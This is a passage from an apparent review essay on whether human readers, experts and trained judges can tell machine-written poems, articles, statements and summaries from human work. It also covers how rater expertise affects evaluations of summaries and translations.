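Readers could even have done well without knowing the poets. Davis proposes a rule that calls a poem machine-written if it is a Shakespearean sonnet, a single couplet, or a set of four-line stanzas rhyming AABB or ABAB. The rule is right about 88% of both the machine's poems and the human ones. Davis wrote it after studying these poems, which inflates that figure, but it also correctly passed 85% of the 702 poems in an anthology. The rule captures ChatGPT's habits. It fails completely on Shakespeare because the real poems and the imitations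 are all sonnets, so it labels all ten as machine-written. To tell those apart, a reader would need to know how Shakespeare uses words.

### Taking a good poem for a human one

Porter and Machery's second experiment suggests what participants relied on instead. Its 696 participants each rated ten poems on fourteen qualities, such as beauty and rhythm. Of these, 230 were told nothing about the authors and had to say, after rating each poem, whether a human or an AI program had written it. They were right 47.3% of the time. When they rated how good the poems were on a seven-point scale, the AI poems averaged 5.30 and the human poems 4.18.

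The human poems were by Chaucer, Shakespeare, Dickinson, Eliot and Lasky, and the machine's poems imitated the other five poets. Readers therefore never compared a poet's work with an imitation of the same poet, and some of the gap may be due to which poets were imitated. For example, readers might have preferred Byron's style to Chaucer's whether a person or a machine wrote the poem.

Chen and colleagues found that for each extra point readers gave a poem, they were 11.5 percentage points more likely to call it human. The increase was almost the same for human and machine poems. Readers liked the machine's poems more, so liking a poem was a misleading sign of human authorship in this experiment.

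If the same slope applies between poems, the machine's lead of 1.12 points in the ratings should have made readers call its poems human roughly 13 percentage points more often than the human poems. The actual difference was only about 6 points (61% against 55%). Readers therefore seem to have had some correct sense of which poems were human, worth about 7 points, but their preference for the machine's poems outweighed it. If they had preferred the human poems by the same margin, they would have been right about 60% of the time. A researcher might then have concluded that they could tell human poems from machine ones, although they would have been judging in the same way.

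Readers may have liked a poem more because they believed a person had written it. In the other two groups, people who were told that poets had written the poems rated them 0.81 points higher than people who were told that an AI program had. Readers in the unlabelled group rated each poem before judging its author, but they had read on the consent page that the study was about authorship, so they may have been guessing who wrote each poem as they read.

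Training doesn't seem to remove the habit, since the link between liking a poem and calling it human was no weaker among participants who write poetry. Chen and colleagues also analysed an online test in which 9,152 people judged whether pictures were human-made and named a favourite. People were 22 percentage points more likely to call a picture human-made if it was their favourite. Self-described art experts were right more often than people who knew nothing about art (67% against 59%), but their favourites influenced them just as much.

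Some participants in the first experiment explained their answers. When they praised a poem's beauty, emotion or meaning, they had answered "human" 90% of the time. When they called the poem generic, soulless or boring, they had answered "human" 7% of the time. These two kinds of explanation make up only about an eighth of the total, and people may have chosen the praise to fit an answer they had already given.

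Participants also said more often of the human poems than of the machine poems that they didn't make sense. Judging obscure poems to be machine-written would have worked well on the near-nonsense that Orekhov's networks produced, but not on a set in which ChatGPT's poems were plain and T. S. Eliot's were obscure.

### Haiku next to good and bad imitations

Oddi, Scardapane and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern with newer models in *Authorship attribution and aesthetic evaluation of AI poetry*. They gave 144 students at Japanese universities a mixture of prize-winning haiku and haiku by one of six models. Students were right about authorship 49% of the time when the model was GPT-5 and 67% of the time when it was a small version of LLaMA-2.

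The students' ratings of a haiku predicted whether they would say a human wrote it (0.79 on a measure where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect), but not whether they would be right (0.51). Experience of reading or writing haiku had weak and inconsistent effects on their accuracy.

The published counts also show that how readers judge a poem depends on the poems shown with it. Students recognised the same human haiku as human 69% of the time when the other haiku came from LLaMA-2, but only 52% of the time when they came from GPT-5. With 24 students in each group, the size of the difference is uncertain, but it is probably not just chance. When a study reports how often readers accept an author's genuine work, that figure therefore also depends on the quality of the imitations shown with it.

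Experience with poetry may not help much with this task. In *Characterizing Human-Likeness in AI Generated Poetry* (2026), 16 people who knew English poetry were right 45% of the time. In *Who Wrote This Line?* (2026), four people with over ten years of schooling in classical Chinese poetry judged 600 poems each and were right 51% of the time on average. One reader's detailed scores imply that about 63% of those poems were machine-written, so answering "machine" every time would have been more accurate than any of the four readers. The poetry experts in the 2018 study that Koziev and Sinev describe did better than other readers, but the poems they judged came from much weaker systems.

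### What 101 readers of stories valued

Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025), in *The Reader is the Metric*, tried to work out what readers value from the ratings they give. They suspected that studies disagree about machine-written fiction because the readers want different things. They reanalysed five datasets with 1,471 texts and 101 readers. In one, ten crowdworkers rated 1,056 short stories. The other four were:

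| Texts | Readers | Preferred the machine's text |
|---|---|---|
| 122 film synopses, by ordinary writers and a small model | 68 business students | 58% |
| 65 comic stories, by people and twelve models | 10 creative writing students | 23% |
| 180 synopses of imaginary films, by the novelist Patricio Pron and GPT-4 | 6 literary experts | 13% |
| 48 stories, from *The New Yorker* and three models | 7 critics and writers | 2% |

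Marco and colleagues measured 17 features of every text, such as sentence length, reading difficulty and how much the emotional tone varies. They started from the idea that a reader gives each feature a weight and adds up the results:

appeal of a text = sum over all features of (reader's weight × amount of the feature)

They trained a separate program for each reader, because simple addition predicted choices less well. Each program was a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees. It learned to use the differences in features between two texts to predict which one the reader had rated higher. They then recorded how much each feature contributed to the predictions and sorted the 101 readers into two groups, putting readers with similar results together.

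One group, mainly the crowdworkers and business students, gave the most weight to sentence length and complexity, range of vocabulary and ease of reading. The other group, mostly experts, gave more weight to variety of themes, rhetorical devices, sentence rhythm and changes of emotional tone. The creative writing students were divided between the two.

These profiles may reflect the texts as much as the readers, since no expert read the texts that the business students read. Pron's synopses vary far more in emotional tone than GPT-4's, which are steadily cheerful. A critic who preferred Pron for his ideas or jokes would appear to value variety of tone, because that feature helps the program tell Pron from GPT-4. The best evidence against this objection comes from the creative writing students, who judged stories from one collection and still fell into both groups. But there were only ten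 of them, and each had read just 13 stories.

The finding that lay readers like a wide vocabulary is particularly doubtful. The measure of vocabulary divides the number of words by a count, so it can't be negative. For the synopses the business students read, the reported averages are −646 for the human texts and −239 for the machine's. Marco and colleagues treat the machine's vocabulary as richer because its average is less negative, but negative averages suggest a fault in the calculation.

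Each reader's program was tested on pairs of texts it had not seen, and the scores were plotted for each dataset. Those scores measure how well a program fitted to one person predicts that person's other choices, not how well the two profiles predict choices. To test the profiles, a researcher would have to assign new readers to one, for example by their training, and predict their choices from it.

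### Two raters under the label "experts"

In *Can Artificial Intelligence Write Like Borges?*, Aleman Manzanarez, de la Cruz Arana and colleagues (2025) seem to offer a more direct comparison. They devised a questionnaire for judging Spanish microfiction, stories of up to 300 words that leave much for the reader to fill in. They conclude that literary experts cared about technique and originality, while enthusiasts preferred accessible, enjoyable stories.

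The two main groups read different stories, so any difference between their ratings could come from the stories. Five literary scholars rated six stories by human authors, and sixteen members of a reading club rated six machine-written ones. Three of those were by ChatGPT-3.5 and three by Monterroso, a small model that the researchers had trained on microfiction.

The study also has a table of "literary experts'" ratings of the machine's stories, though the text attributes those ratings to the leaders of the reading club. There seem to have been only two raters, since nearly every standard deviation in the table is 0, 0.7, 1.4, 2.1 or 2.8, the only values possible when two people rate in whole points from 1 to 5. On whether the first Monterroso story has more than a literal meaning, the standard deviation is 2.8, so one rater gave it 1 and the other gave it 5.

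These two people both gave that story full marks for credibility, while the club members gave it an average of 1.9. They also found the language of the stories less original than the members did. Yet both groups rated ChatGPT's stories higher overall than Monterroso's, so the study gives little reason to think that experts would have picked a different system.

On the questionnaire, raters said whether a story reminded them of another text and whether they would give it as a present. Despite the paper's title, they did not judge whether it sounded like Borges or any other particular author.

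### A different taste is not an error

General readers have a good defence against much of this criticism. Porter and Machery think their participants preferred the machine's poems because those poems were easier to understand and conveyed a mood or theme more clearly. If someone reads poems once, on a screen, and enjoys the clearer ones more, it's hard to say what they got wrong. Davis calls ChatGPT's poems banal and considers it close to an objective truth that the real Whitman is better, but even Davis says that preferring the cheerful imitation "may be perfectly reasonable".

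Aleman Manzanarez and colleagues object that Porter and Machery relied on people who rarely read poetry. This is a fair objection to conclusions about literary value, but it matters little if the question is what most people enjoy, because most people rarely read poetry. Professors would be the wrong people to ask about popular taste, and Marco and colleagues' experts, who almost never preferred a machine's story to one from *The New Yorker*, might also predict it poorly. A poetry publisher, though, would learn more from the tenth of Porter and Machery's participants who read poetry more than a few times a year, since they are more likely to buy poetry books.

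Readers also disagreed about quality long before chatbots. For *Practical Criticism* (1929), I. A. Richards gave students thirteen poems without the poets' names. In George Orwell's account, which Davis quotes, the students praised some bombast by Alfred Noyes, and one felt only disgust at a sonnet by John Donne. Orwell thought this showed that many poetry lovers can't tell good poems from bad. The students' responses are evidence of what they enjoyed, but Orwell's conclusion also requires a standard of quality that doesn't depend on readers' enjoyment.

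Some answers that look like errors may also be expressions of taste. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* found that some Amazon reviewers use "AI-generated" as shorthand for generic or shallow writing, without meaning that a machine wrote the book. Similarly, a participant who calls a poem machine-written may partly mean that it is dull.

### When the question is about one author

The defence fails when the question is whether a text resembles a particular author's work, because that work rules out some answers. A reader who thinks that ChatGPT's neat rhyming stanzas are typical of Whitman is mistaken, however many other readers agree. Reading a few pages of Whitman should correct the mistake, though the reader might still prefer the imitation.

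Judging resemblance is still partly a matter of opinion. Davis notes that the imitations often catch a poet's mood, with the Whitman ones celebratory and the Plath ones pained and angry. A reader who cares more about mood than form could call the Whitman imitation a fair likeness, and counting its rhymes wouldn't prove that reader wrong. The clearest errors involve things an author hardly ever does.

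Asking about style and enjoyment separately is sensible, but readers' enjoyment may still affect their style ratings. In the fifty-author study, ratings of style and quality tended to rise and fall together. Some of that link is probably legitimate, since a clumsy passage is a poor imitation of a good writer. To find out how much of it comes from enjoyment, researchers could include genuine passages that most people find difficult or unpleasant. Readers who judge by style should accept these as the author's work, while readers who judge by enjoyment will tend to reject them.

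## People who know the generating system

A judge who has never read Whitman can still reject an imitation of his work by recognising the machine that wrote it. The evidence for this kind of knowledge is stronger than for the other kinds, because a few people who edit or write with chatbots can identify machine-written articles with very few mistakes. It's less clear how common these people are or how they learned to do it. Nearly all the evidence comes from judges deciding whether a human or a machine wrote a text, so it doesn't show whether they can tell a good imitation of an author from a bad one.

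### Showing judges some examples first

*Automatic Detection of Generated Text is Easiest when Humans are Fooled* (Ippolito, Callison-Burch and colleagues, 2019) showed raters passages of web text, half written by people and half by GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019. Raters guessed whether a person or the model had written each passage after reading about a dozen words, then guessed again each time the visible text doubled, until they had read the whole passage of well over a hundred words. Crowdworkers were right about half the time even on the full passages. When they voted "definitely", they chose a human writer more than 70% of the time.

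The researchers then gave the same task to university students, after going through ten examples with them as a group. The students split their "definitely" votes almost evenly and correctly judged 71% of the full passages, a chance-corrected score of 0.43. The best students scored 85% or more.

Ippolito and colleagues call these students expert raters, although the ten examples are the only source of expertise they describe. The students must have noticed something in the texts to improve. Trusting the texts less would not have been enough, because when half the texts are by a machine, someone who can't tell the difference will be right half the time however often they answer "human". But the students may also have read more carefully than people paid by the task, and the study can't separate that from the effect of the examples.

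Clark and colleagues made a fairer comparison by training new groups of the same kind of crowdworkers. One group read advice, such as to look for repetition and not to rely on grammar. Another judged three practice texts and saw the right answer and an explanation after each. A third did the same with pairs of texts. On GPT-3, where untrained workers had done no better than guessing, these groups scored 52%, 55% and 53% respectively. Only the improvement from single practice texts was statistically significant, and it wasn't significant for stories, news or recipes taken separately.

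The practice texts raised confidence more than accuracy. The share of "definitely" answers went from about 50% to 65%, while accuracy rose by five points. Practice also doubled the share of people's reasons that concerned content, to 50%. Untrained workers had mostly mentioned grammar, spelling and style, which GPT-3 handled well.

Three examples may be too few, but the model had also improved. Untrained workers in the same study were right 57.9% of the time on GPT-2, so the change from GPT-2 to GPT-3 lowered accuracy more than the training raised it.

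Before the main study, Clark and colleagues ran a pilot with 22 crowdworkers and 11 graduate students in natural language processing. The students presumably knew well what text from such models tends to look like. The most accurate raters looked at features such as repetition and were less likely to mention style. The pilot was small, but its result is a reason for caution in research on imitation, where researchers ask raters to judge style.

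### Selecting five experts

Russell and colleagues gave their judges 300 articles in five batches of 60. Half came from American publications such as the *New York Times* and *National Geographic*, and GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet or OpenAI's o1-Pro generated the other half for the same headlines. In two of the batches, the researchers disguised the machine-generated articles. Nobody told the judges whether their answers were right.

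Russell and colleagues began with five freelancers. Four did little better than guessing, but the fifth, who edited machine-written text every day, got 58 of the first 60 articles right. So they recruited ten more people who edited or wrote for a living and used language models often. These ten took a short test of five articles that most of the first group had got wrong. Those who got at least four right went on to the rest of the 60, and anyone who got at least 54 right counted as an expert. Five failed the short test and one failed the long one, which left four to join the original editor.

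The paper's title says that people who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate detectors, but six of these ten did not qualify. The main text mentions only the four who did, and the others appear in an appendix. Someone who judges 80% of such difficult articles correctly would still fail the short test about a quarter of the time, so some of those rejected may have been good judges. But because the study kept only the people who did well, it can't show how well frequent users do on average.

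Selection also inflates the experts' scores on the first 60 articles, because the researchers used those articles to choose them. The other 240 are a fair test. The published rates of hits and false alarms give these accuracies:

| Judge | First 60 articles | Next 240 articles |
|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 97% | 95% |
| Expert 2 | 98% | 85% |
| Expert 3 | 90% | 76% |
| Expert 4 | 92% | 97% |
| Expert 5 | 97% | 96% |
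| Majority vote | 100% | 99.6% |

The experts individually averaged about 90% on the new articles, far above anything untrained readers have managed on comparable text. Their majority vote was wrong on only one machine-written article and no human-written ones. It did so well because the experts made different mistakes. In the batch where o1-Pro's articles were not disguised, Expert 3 identified only 5 of the 30 machine-written articles, but each of the other four experts identified at least 27.

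The four non-experts were right about 52% of the time on average. One was a writer, another was an English tutor, copywriter and author who had never used a language model, and a third worked in finance and used chatbots every day, though not for writing. Neither writing expertise nor daily chatbot use seems to be enough alone, although there were only four non-experts and the paper doesn't report their individual scores. All five experts worked with text for a living, so testing whether writing expertise is necessary would require people who write with chatbots all day but have no training in writing, such as office workers who use them for every email.

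### Emily, Sarah and the word "says"

The experts explained each answer in a paragraph. They mentioned vocabulary in 53% of their explanations, sentence structure in 36%, and grammar and punctuation in 25%. Originality and how quotations sounded each came up in a little under a quarter.

Some of the experts' clues were very specific. One expert noticed the names that models give to invented people, and nearly two thirds of GPT-4o's articles and 70% of Claude's contained an Emily or a Sarah. Another checked whether quotations sounded like speech, and a third checked whether each detail served a purpose. The non-experts often looked at the right features but drew the wrong conclusions from them. They thought correct grammar suggested a human writer, but the human articles contained more errors. They also took a neutral tone as a sign of a machine, which is a poor rule for newspaper articles.

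The meaning of a clue can also reverse over time. In Clark and colleagues' pilot, the best raters treated repetition as a sign of a machine. Four years later, Russell and colleagues' experts treated one kind of repetition as a sign of a person, because journalists write "says" repeatedly while the models tended to use "notes" and "explains". Someone who had learned to spot GPT-3 and had not kept up since might have been misled.

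### Using chatbots and learning the right answers

In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts*, Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2025) had 254 Czech speakers each read 17 pairs of short passages, one by a person and one by GPT-4o, and say which was the human's. How often people worked with AI did not significantly predict their accuracy, although more frequent users should generally be better judges if familiarity with chatbots is what matters.

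This evidence against Russell and colleagues is weaker than it appears. The question covered any work with AI, so a student who asked a chatbot every day to explain statistics would have counted as a heavy user. The estimate's margin of error is also wide enough that daily users could be right about 70% of the time when people who never use AI are right 50% of the time.

The experiment's main result suggests that feedback better explains where the skill comes from. Half the participants learned after each pair whether they had been right. They averaged 65% accuracy, compared with 55% for the others, or 0.30 compared with 0.11 after correcting for chance. The fitted trend implies that the group with feedback began at roughly 55% and was close to 75% by the end, while the other group did not improve. Both groups read the same kinds of passages for the same length of time, so reading machine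 text was not enough for people to improve unless they also learned which text it was.

People who edit a chatbot's drafts always know that a machine wrote the text, but people scrolling through social media almost never know whether one did. *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?* (2025) describes an experiment by Chein and colleagues in which fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, was the only strong predictor of how well people recognised machine text. Their use of social media and smartphones did not predict it. The finance worker's daily use may have been no help for a similar reason, if that work involved asking for information and not reading the prose closely.

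Milička and colleagues also asked participants which text was easier to read. Without feedback, people's odds of being right were about eight times higher when the text they found easier was the human's, so they were evidently treating ease of reading as a sign of a human writer. With feedback, the ratio fell to about three. People without feedback were also wrong most often when they felt most certain, and at the highest level of confidence they did worse than chance. Neither pattern of overconfidence appeared in the feedback group. A researcher who selects raters by their confidence could therefore end up with the worst ones, unless those raters have had feedback.

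In a larger study, *Can Humans Tell?*, Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026) asked 1,054 people to rate news fragments on a scale from certainly machine to certainly human. On average, the ratings did not differ between human-written and machine-written fragments. People who said they were familiar with fake news were more accurate (a correlation of 0.35). The researchers call this an effect of domain expertise, but the study's design can't show that expertise helps.

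Machines wrote about 98% of the fragments, so anyone inclined to suspect a machine would usually be right without noticing anything in the text. People who think a lot about fake news may simply be more suspicious. The comparison between human and machine text is also imprecise, because only about fifty of the 2,318 judgements can have concerned human text. That total is inconsistent with Loth and colleagues' statement that each participant rated at least five fragments, which would have produced more than 5,000 judgements.

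Reviews on Amazon offer some evidence from outside the laboratory. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* found that reviewers suspected machine authorship in 13 of 37 critical reviews of bestsellers about generative AI, compared with at most 6% of critical reviews in any other category. Readers of such books probably know chatbots well, so they may be recognising real machine text. But these books may also contain more of it, or their subject may prompt the suspicion, and nobody checked who had written the books.

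### Teachers, surgeons and admissions staff

People who read one kind of text for a living might also be expected to notice when a machine has written it. The systematic review *Is it Cake or is it AI?* covers 30 studies from 2025 and 2026, many of them with professional judges. Two of the results appear to conflict. In one study, 60 students on a master's course in education judged essays written to resemble those of 17-year-olds and were right 49.9% of the time. In the other, *Human or Machine?* (Goodman, Lee and colleagues, 2025), two people who assessed applicants to a doctoral programme in physical therapy judged personal statements and were right 97% and 99% of the time.

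Luck can't explain the second result. To score 99%, a rater must have judged at least 67 statements, and guessing would almost never get that many right. The two raters' kappa of 0.92 adds little, since two people this accurate would agree on nearly every statement anyway. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* treats the number of raters as the sample size when it calculates margins of error, so its interval for this study runs from roughly a third to 100%. That interval is too wide for the accuracy of these two raters, but it fairly reflects how little their results show about other assessors.

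Experience reading applications doesn't explain the gap, because other people with that experience have done much worse. Seventeen members of medical school admissions committees were right 56% of the time, and eight spine surgeons and trainees could not tell the difference. In *Can ChatGPT Fool the Match?*, two plastic surgeons each judged 22 statements, and one was right about 16 and the other about 13. Reviewers in *Comparison of Internal Medicine Residency Application Personal Statements Generated by GPT 4* did better. They were right 75% of the time, and their accuracy rose by about 3 points for every ten more statements they read.

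This last detail suggests one way the physical therapy raters could have done so well. If one model writes dozens of statements to similar instructions, the statements will tend to resemble one another, and a careful reader may start to recognise them as a group. The raters would then be learning about the generator during the test. The high scores alone don't show whether Goodman and colleagues' statements were this uniform, which depends on how the team produced them.

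The quality of the statements may matter too. *Death of the Personal Statement* (2025), the study of medical school applications, found that readers tended to think humans had written the statements they scored highly. This habit misled them because the machine's statements scored slightly better than the real ones (5.0 against 4.7), as it misled the readers of ChatGPT's poems. In the internal medicine study, the same habit would have helped, because the real statements scored 0.7 points higher on a ten-point scale. The gap between 56% and 75% could therefore come largely from which statements were better. This is uncertain, because reviewers may also have marked a statement down once they suspected a machine had written it.

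The education students' result is weak evidence about experienced teachers, because the students were still training and may have marked few essays. Milička and colleagues describe an earlier study in which novice teachers generally could not tell machine-written essays from those by learners of English. Experienced teachers did slightly better on good essays but failed on weak ones. They may not have expected a chatbot to write badly on request. An essay meant to resemble a 17-year-old's work would cause the same difficulty.

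Other professional or personal knowledge has helped just as little. According to the review, 45 licensed psychologists and psychotherapists could not tell a model's mental health advice from an expert's, and oral surgeons correctly identified the source of full research manuscripts 54% of the time. *Do LLMs produce texts with "human-like" lexical diversity?* (2025) mentions a study in which trained applied linguists failed to identify machine-written abstracts. *Discerning Authorship in Online Health Communities* (2026) found that having lived with back pain or diabetes did not help people judge the authorship of replies to questions about that condition, although everyone did better on back pain. The review also reports a score of 100%, but from only two poets, who identified a machine's poem.

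These judges knew what a good essay, diagnosis or application looks like, and current chatbots can usually produce one. Russell and colleagues' experts, by contrast, knew how chatbots differ from people when both do the job competently.

### When the model changes

This knowledge may go out of date. It may even fail within a single model, because much depends on how the program running the model picks words. A language model gives every possible next word a probability, and the program picks one. When Ippolito and colleagues limited GPT-2 to its 40 most probable words, raters were right 64% of the time. With a much wider range, raters were right 77% of the time, because the program sometimes picked an odd word and the passage stopped making sense. Automatic detectors caught the first kind of text most easily because it contained too few rare words, which people don't notice.

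Russell and colleagues' experts mostly coped with a change of model, but two had trouble. Expert 2 relied heavily on ChatGPT's favourite words and had never used Claude. In the batch that included Claude's articles, this expert caught 80% of Claude's articles but also labelled 30% of the human-written ones as machine-generated, compared with none in the first batch. Three others who had never used Claude caught nearly all of its articles, so the problem was relying on one kind of clue. Expert 3 had come to treat contractions and slang as signs of a human writer, and o1-Pro used both.

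All the models in that study date from 2024, and studies with newer models provide only limited evidence about how well people recognize machine text. Loth and colleagues published in 2026 but tested nothing more recent than GPT-4o. The commenter who picked out both of Hanania's op-eds in May 2026 relied on familiar signs of machine writing, so at least some of those signs were still useful then.

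Experiments with models as judges suggest that a company's models keep broad habits longer than favourite words. Desai and colleagues asked Claude Opus 5.5 which company's model had written various stories, news articles and op-eds. It named the right company for 98% of the texts from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, including those from two models released after it. It never named the exact model for texts from the 24 models released in 2026, so it apparently recognised new models by their resemblance to older ones from the same company. Claude and Google's Gemini 4 Argon described habits such as GPT's aphorisms, the quiet endings of Claude's stories and the stock names Gemini gives to invented people.

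An editor might benefit from the same continuity, and models from different companies also share some habits. The three best judges among the models attributed at least 89% of the texts by the Chinese models Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 to Claude, so a person who knows Claude may find those texts familiar too. But Opus 5.5 has probably processed far more machine text than any editor has read, and it may detect features that people can't.

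Desai and colleagues cite research finding that recent models from different companies share a dense style that people find harder to read. If so, raters with the bad habit of assuming that the easier text is human-written would now often be right, even if they had no skill at telling the two apart.

Fine-tuning is a harder problem than a new release because it can remove the familiar habits altogether, as it seems to have done in the imitations of fifty authors. Russell and colleagues didn't test any fine-tuned models. Their experts' most common clues were vocabulary and sentence structure, which are among the first things a model would learn from an author's books. Clues in the content, such as an invented quotation that sounds wrong, might last longer. A judge who expects clichés and finds none could also become confident that a person wrote the text, much as o1-Pro's slang reassured Expert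 3.

Researchers who rely on such judges should therefore test them on the system under study, and again when it changes. Sixty texts are enough to rule out guessing, since a guesser would almost never get 54 of them right. Showing the judges the answers afterwards would take almost no effort, and Milička and colleagues' results suggest it would improve their judgments.

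## Raters who have read or written the original document

A rater who knows chatbots well may be able to tell that a machine wrote the summary of a thriller, but not whether the heroine had a brief affair with a doctor in Bangkok, as the summary says. (In the book, they are married.) When the source is a document, raters can check many such details against it. Researchers have therefore hired people who had read the book, or asked the person who wrote it, but they have hardly ever tested whether such people judge better than others. The best comparisons come from translation, where researchers varied the raters' training and gave nearly everyone the original text.

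### Hiring people who had already read the book

In *FABLES*, Kim, Chang and colleagues (2024) had readers check machine-written summaries of whole books, nearly all of them novels. They avoided famous books because language models have probably seen summaries of those, and they thought paying people to read new ones would be too expensive. Instead, they recruited 14 people who said they had recently read new books for pleasure, bought 26 of the books these people named, and had five models summarise each. GPT-4 split the summaries into 3,158 claims. The readers marked each claim as faithful, unfaithful, partly supported or impossible to verify, and could search the book's text as they worked.

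Every rater in *FABLES* had already read the book, so the study has no measure of how much this helped. Readers spent about 11 hours on each book and were paid $200. A comparison group of newcomers would have had to read the book first, which takes about six hours for the average length of roughly 90,000 words and would have added about $110 per book at the same rate. Later work has sometimes used even fewer readers. *Context-Aware Hierarchical Merging for Long Document Summarization* (2025) reports human checks on summaries of a single book, because hiring people to read more would have cost too much.

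The clearest advantage of having read a whole book is probably noticing what a summary leaves out. A rater who hasn't read the book can search the text to check whether one character confronts another, but can't search for an event that the summary never mentions. The readers complained of omissions in 52% to 85% of the summaries, depending on the model. They also noticed that some summaries overemphasized the ending and neglected the beginning.

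Readers also needed some understanding of the story to refute many of the false claims. Kim and colleagues analysed 205 of them and found that half could be refuted only by indirect reasoning. For example, one summary said that a character was under pressure from his father to join the family business, whereas the father bribes people to get his son his dream job. One reader could tell right away whether a claim about a book's themes was true, but struggled to find a passage that proved it.

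### Writers judging summaries of their own stories

Subbiah, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Reading Subtext*, asked nine writers to judge summaries of their own short stories. The writers had never put the 25 stories online, so the models had not seen them, and they could judge the summaries quickly because they knew the stories so well. Eight of the nine had a writing degree, so the study combines craft expertise with a writer's familiarity with their own work.

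Seven of the writers also marked individual errors. They found 104 errors about characters, events or settings, and another 104 interpretations that the story didn't support. In one story, the line "The cold settled into me" was meant to imply the narrator dies on a summit, but the summary said the narrator had decided to stay there.

Another careful reader might also have caught that mistake. Other objections depended on what the writer had intended. One writer complained that a summary described a story's ending as contented when it was meant to be contemplative. If most readers also found the ending contented, the summary would be a fair account of how people read the story. Writers don't always know best about their own work, and one praised a summary for an analysis the writer had never thought of.

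The writers were the only human judges, so the study can't show which errors other readers would have missed. Four of the nine writers supplied 20 of the 25 stories, so the results depend heavily on those four people. Having a few strangers read each story and judge the same summaries would have helped with both problems.

### Automatic judges and a second reader

Both studies compared their raters with automatic judges. Kim and colleagues used 723 claims from seven books, and readers had marked 69 of the claims as false. They scored the judges by F1, which combines the share of false claims that a judge flags with the share of the claims it flags that are false. The best judge, Claude 3 Opus given the entire book, scored 0.58 on the false claims. GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.39 with the entire book and 0.26 with only the passages that readers had quoted as evidence. Those passages often made little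 sense to anyone who hadn't read the book, for instance because they used pronouns instead of names. With no text at all, GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.17, about the same as calling every claim false.

These scores treat one reader's answers as correct. For two of the books, a second reader judged the same 115 claims and agreed with the first on 91% of them. Kappa was lower, at 0.62, because most claims were true. If we count every label except "faithful" as an objection, and assume that the two readers objected equally often, each objected to about 15 claims and they shared only about 10 objections, which is equivalent to an F1 of 0.67.

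The best automatic judge, a model from early 2024, disagreed with the readers only slightly more than two readers disagreed with each other. This comparison favors the model, because its test left out the partly supported claims, which are more subjective. Even people who had read the book evidently overlooked or disputed about a third of each other's objections.

In *Reading Subtext*, Claude 2.1 gave 85% of the summaries the top mark for faithfulness, while the writers gave it to 27%. Claude's faithfulness marks had almost no correlation with the writers', and GPT-4's had a correlation of 0.37. GPT-4 was stricter than the writers about whether a summary covered the important parts of the plot. Subbiah and colleagues also tried the claim-by-claim method from *FABLES*, which rated all three models' summaries as 99% faithful on average, although the writers rated one model far below the other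 two. We can infer little from these results about how well current models would do.

### Reading the story for the job

Raters don't need prior knowledge of a document if it is short enough to read on the spot. In *STORYSUMM*, Subbiah, Ladhak and colleagues (2024) used 32 Reddit stories, most of them less than a page long, and 96 machine-written summaries. They asked different groups whether each summary was consistent with its story. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk judged 97% of the summaries consistent, freelancers on the hiring site Upwork 64%, and the researchers 45%.

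All these people had the same story in front of them, so the differences must come from care, skill or motivation. Researchers comparing a novel's readers with ordinary crowd workers could easily find a gap this large and wrongly attribute it to knowledge of the novel.

The procedure also affected which errors people found. Three Upwork freelancers judged every summary sentence by sentence and missed some serious errors, even though their kappa was 0.85, which researchers would normally take as a sign that the labels are right. In one story, the narrator prays for a woman to be his valentine, says "Her heart was mine", and cuts out her heart to eat it. The summary describes him as dreaming of love, an error that is obvious once someone points it out.

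Three of the researchers judged whole summaries and discussed their disagreements. They found errors that the freelancers had missed, but missed 10 of the 21 that two of the three freelancers had caught. Another group of freelancers, who received a list of possible errors from GPT-4 before judging, caught 16 of those 21 but also accepted some of GPT-4's wrong suggestions. *Evaluating Small Language Models for News Summarization* (2025) shows that experts rating news summaries agree with one another more than crowd workers do, but experts who agree can still miss errors, as the freelancers did.

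### How professional translators changed a ranking

Studies of translation come closer to separating expertise from procedure. In *Experts, Errors, and Context*, Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) re-evaluated translations of news articles from the 2020 WMT competition. They compared ten sets of translations from English into German, three of them by humans, and ten from Chinese into English, two of them by humans.

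The competition already had its own ratings, and the researchers added three more sets. Crowd workers produced one set and professional translators another, both by scoring each segment (usually a sentence) from 0 to 6. For the third, a separate group of professionals marked every error, using a version of a scheme called Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM). The penalty was 1 point for a minor error (0.1 for minor punctuation), 5 for a major one and 25 if the whole segment was garbled. The table shows where each human translation ranked.

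| Human translation | Competition | Crowd, 0–6 | Professionals, 0–6 | Professionals marking errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German B | 1st | 1st | 1st | 1st |
| German A | 4th | 2nd | 2nd | 2nd |
| German P (reworded) | 10th | 5th | 3rd | 3rd |
| English A | not rated | 2nd | 1st | 1st |
| English B | 9th of 9 | 7th | 2nd | 2nd |

When professionals replaced crowd workers, every human translation ranked above every machine translation. Switching from scoring to marking errors didn't change the position of any human translation and barely changed the order of the machine translations. So the professionals' expertise, or something that went with it, affected the ranking much more than the error-marking procedure did.

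Freitag and colleagues argue that marking errors shows a larger gap between human and machine translations than a single score does, but the two methods use different units. When professionals marked errors, the best human translation's lead over the best machine was slightly smaller relative to the spread among the machines. Developers can see what to fix from marked errors, though, which they can't do from a single score.

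The crowd workers ranked the seven machine translations into German in almost the same order as the professionals did, disagreeing on only one of the 21 possible pairs. The two groups disagreed mainly over the reworded German translation, whose writers had paraphrased an existing one as much as possible. The researchers think that crowd workers favour literal translations because these are easier to rate, while professionals can see that a freer one is also correct.

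Other differences between the groups could have contributed. Each segment got three ratings from professionals but only one from the crowd, and the professionals may have been more careful, as the Upwork freelancers seem to have been. The professionals also varied in severity. The harshest of the six who marked errors in the English translations took off nearly twice as many points as the most lenient.

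None of this tests the effect of already knowing the document. In the three new sets of ratings, every rater could see the original article, and the study compares raters with different levels of translation expertise. Only the competition's Chinese-to-English raters worked without the original. They compared each translation with a human reference translation and ranked the other human translation last. Not seeing the Chinese may have misled them, but they also used a different scale.

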